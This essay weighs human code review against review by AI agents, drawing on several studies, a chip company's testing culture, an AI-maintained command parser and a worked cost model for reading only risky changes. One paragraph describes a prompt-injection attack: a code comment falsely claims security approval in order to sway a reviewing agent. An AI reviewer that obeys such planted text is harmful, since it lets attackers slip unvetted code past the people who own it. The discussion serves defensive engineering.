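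Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that people have become less willing to merge agents' work without reviewing it. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

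Averages also hide large differences between projects. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open. A team therefore has to measure its own review queue to find out whether review is slowing it down.

In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed they had been 20% faster, as Dubach recounts. Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that developers spent a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code to make it fit the project. Others lost time writing prompts or waiting for results.

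Those tools are now far out of date. METR tried to update the result, but the comparison depended too much on which tasks developers chose to include. In February 2026, it proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to reduce the problem.

### The case against mandatory human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams no longer need a person to approve every change. He lists the usual goals of review as finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. In his view, an agent can read the full files, the tests and the history of every function a change touches, and can do this for every change without tiring. It can also correct style itself and explain each change to anyone who asks. Monperrus accepts that a team would lose informal conversations, and suggests pair programming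 and mentoring instead.

In his view, having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. Agents' mistakes are often hidden in plausible-looking code, and finding them takes more effort than most reviewers can spare, so reviewers see that the tests pass and click "approve". If they do study every change, the review queue grows with the agents' output. Even before agents, developers in large organisations spent 10% to 15% of their working hours on review.

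The review queue grew at the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, which supports the second half of this argument. The first half has less support, because reviewers at those firms also wrote more comments, which is evidence against the idea that they were approving changes without really reviewing them.

Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies partly on benchmark scores, such as agents solving more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks. Those scores measure how well agents write patches, not how well they judge them, and the benchmark's tests accept many wrong patches. The maintainers in METR's study would have merged far fewer patches than passed the tests. When Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished changes, the models were right only 53% of the time. Monperrus also cites studies in which AI reviewers' comments were often about as good as people's, but writing a useful comment is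 easier than deciding that a change has nothing wrong with it.

An agent reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. Monperrus proposes using several agents, based on different models or prompts, and merging a change only when all agree. He would also have the agents report their uncertainty and, for security, add models that specialise in finding vulnerabilities.

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. In an experiment that Monperrus co-wrote, agents' programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. On TestSuiteBench, combining tests by three companies' models barely increased the share of faults detected. Requiring all the agents to agree also holds up correct changes. If each of three agents wrongly rejects one correct change in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they block 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of correct changes,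 which somebody then has to review.

An attacker can also write instructions for the reviewing agent into the code. For example, they might add a comment saying that the security team has already approved the file. Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this problem, and that it doesn't affect human reviewers.

Others object that agents can't judge whether a change suits a system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that people reviewing single changes rarely judge this either, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places to do it. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. His proposal is less radical than its title suggests because it would end mandatory review only for routine changes.

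### A chip company that rarely reviewed code

Centaur, the processor company where Luu spent a decade, worked without routine review long before coding agents existed. Engineers asked for a review only when they wanted a second opinion on something especially tricky. They relied instead on the constant random testing described earlier, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

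Before submitting a change, an engineer at Centaur ran a short list of tests that took about ten minutes on the fastest machines the company could buy. The other machines kept running tests to find new failures. One or two engineers sorted through these, discarded the false alarms and repaired the test generators that had caused them. When a test found a real bug, Centaur kept the test permanently. The full collection eventually took three months to run on the company's machines.

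Luu estimates that Centaur spent 55% of its time on testing. The company had as many test engineers as designers. It spent roughly 10% of its time in a "freeze", when everyone looked for bugs instead of adding features, and half of the remaining 90% also went into testing. Testing was a career of its own at Centaur, which Luu considers probably the most important difference from a typical software company.

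Luu is therefore comfortable shipping agents' code that nobody has reviewed. Many companies consider that too risky, but Luu estimates that a typical software company, which relies on review, ships perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person as Centaur did. The comparison is rough because the companies differ in many other ways. A chip maker can't easily replace a faulty product after selling it, so it has more reason to invest in testing. A processor's instructions also have precisely defined results, which gives the tests a reliable oracle. Luu has often heard such objections but, after using the method on other software, no longer finds them convincing.

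A team won't get Centaur's results just by dropping code review. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, describes the tests that models write as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu warns that when agents make hundreds of changes a day, anything the tests don't protect soon gets worse. Luu hasn't yet managed to build a group of agents that keeps improving software without outside feedback, either from people or from monitoring after release. Luu's current employer still has a person review each fix from the support-ticket pipeline.

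### A parser whose owner rarely reads the code

Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes a recent project that works in a similar way. ShellSyntaxTree is a parser that breaks terminal commands into their parts. Stannard's AI assistant, Netclaw, uses it to decide whether a command matches one the user has already approved, such as `git pull`. If the parser makes a mistake, Netclaw may run a command the user never approved. Thousands of installations depend on the parser, but Stannard rarely reads its code and recently left Codex working on it unattended for about two and a half days.

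Stannard gives three reasons why this works. First, the parser has a narrow job. It describes how a command is built, not whether it is safe, and it reports when a command is too complex to analyse, so the agent never has to make it guess. Second, the results are quick to check. Stannard collected thousands of commands from real use, with the correct result for each, and the parser can process thousands of them in under a minute. Third, Stannard also develops Netclaw, so each new version of the parser gets a quick trial in a real product, and any failure becomes another test.

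The project still takes a lot of human effort. Stannard writes specifications, looks for examples and counterexamples in Netclaw's records, and checks whether the parser's guide makes sense to other developers. Some changes break things that used to work. Stannard gives no error rate, so the project shows that this way of working is possible but not how safe it is.

Stannard still advises people to read most code that models write. Ordinary applications handle user data and passwords and connect to other systems, which makes them hard to verify with reasonable effort. In the bill app, `split_bill` has all three of the parser's advantages, but the code that charges diners' cards doesn't, because its results depend on a payment company the team doesn't control.

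### What would get lost without human readers

Someone has to answer for a change that overcharges diners. The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. A team can decide in advance who is accountable, but that person can't do much to prevent mistakes without understanding the change.

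Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which found that reviewers rarely catch deep logical errors, and that review is mainly useful for spreading knowledge and making code easier to maintain. This weakens the case for using review to find bugs. But it also suggests that a team without reviewers would lose benefits its tests can't replace, because tests measure maintainability poorly. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, quotes data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Code churn, a measure of how much code gets rewritten or deleted, rose by 861% as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Some of that increase may be harmless experimentation, but it is consistent with the concern that agents produce code that doesn't last.

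Reading also keeps people familiar with the code. If nobody on the bill app's team reads routine changes for a year, fewer people will be able to judge a risky one. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from thousands of blog posts and online discussions. They conclude that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work.

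Agents also can't check requirements that nobody has told them about. Suppose the bill app's owner promised a restaurant that refunds would arrive the same day, and only the team knows about the promise. If an agent moves refunds to a weekly batch, the change may pass every test and automated review, but a colleague who remembers the promise would object. Monperrus makes an exception for such cases, but a team can't always tell in advance which changes the exception covers.

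AI reviewers can still help people. When Jellyfish gave its own developers an AI review tool, they more than doubled their output, reviewers requested 39% fewer changes, and bugs per developer fell by 20%. This was a small trial by a company in the industry, and developers who used the tool submitted pull requests 82% smaller than other people's, which may explain much of the improvement. Among the firms in Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1% had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing, and approvals took longer than before.

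### Reading only the risky changes

Many people take a middle position, with automated checks handling routine changes and people reading the rest. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that he would sort changes by how they could fail and how far the damage would spread, regardless of who wrote them. Engineers who own the relevant code would review changes to payments, access rules, database structure and interfaces that other programs rely on. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes go out without human review.

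Reading a change is worthwhile if it prevents more work than it takes. In a hypothetical example, 5% of the changes that pass the bill app's automated checks are still wrong, and a reviewer who reads for 20 minutes catches half of those. If a fault later takes 600 minutes to deal with, reading a change saves

0.05 × 0.5 × 600 = 15 minutes

on average, so it isn't worth 20 minutes. A fault in the refund code might take 6,000 minutes, and reading that code then saves 150. The dividing line is a fault that takes 800 minutes.

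Suppose 20 of the team's 100 weekly changes are as risky as the refund code. If reviewers read only those, they spend 400 minutes a week instead of 2,000. The team still saves 400 minutes a week after accounting for the time lost to extra faults in the other 80 changes. But it loses an average of 130 minutes for each risky change it mistakes for a routine one. With four such mistakes among the 20, the team would do better to read everything.

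Sorting changes correctly is therefore essential, but 68% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need more scrutiny. A build server can require an owner's approval whenever a change touches certain files, such as those for payments. That rule would miss a change to a shared rounding function, which could alter every refund without touching a payment file. The rule should also cover any code that the payment system depends on.

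The calculation also assumes that only 5% of the changes that pass the automated checks are wrong. If the true figure were 10%, reading even a routine change would save 30 minutes and be worth the effort. A team with weak tests should improve them before it stops reading changes.

Few teams collect the data they need to know which situation they are in. In the survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said their organisations track no review measures. CodeRabbit records the faults each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review have to send all their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

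Woodruff expects companies to pressure reviewers because so much potential output depends on them. Speed alone is a misleading measure of review because smaller changes and better tests would shorten the time to approval, but so would approving changes without understanding them.

A team can tell them apart by reading a random sample of the routine changes. If the bill app's reviewers read one in ten, they read 8 changes a week, or 80 in ten weeks. If 5% of the changes are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, they should find about two. If they find six, the true rate is probably closer to 15%, and the team should go back to reading routine changes until its tests improve.
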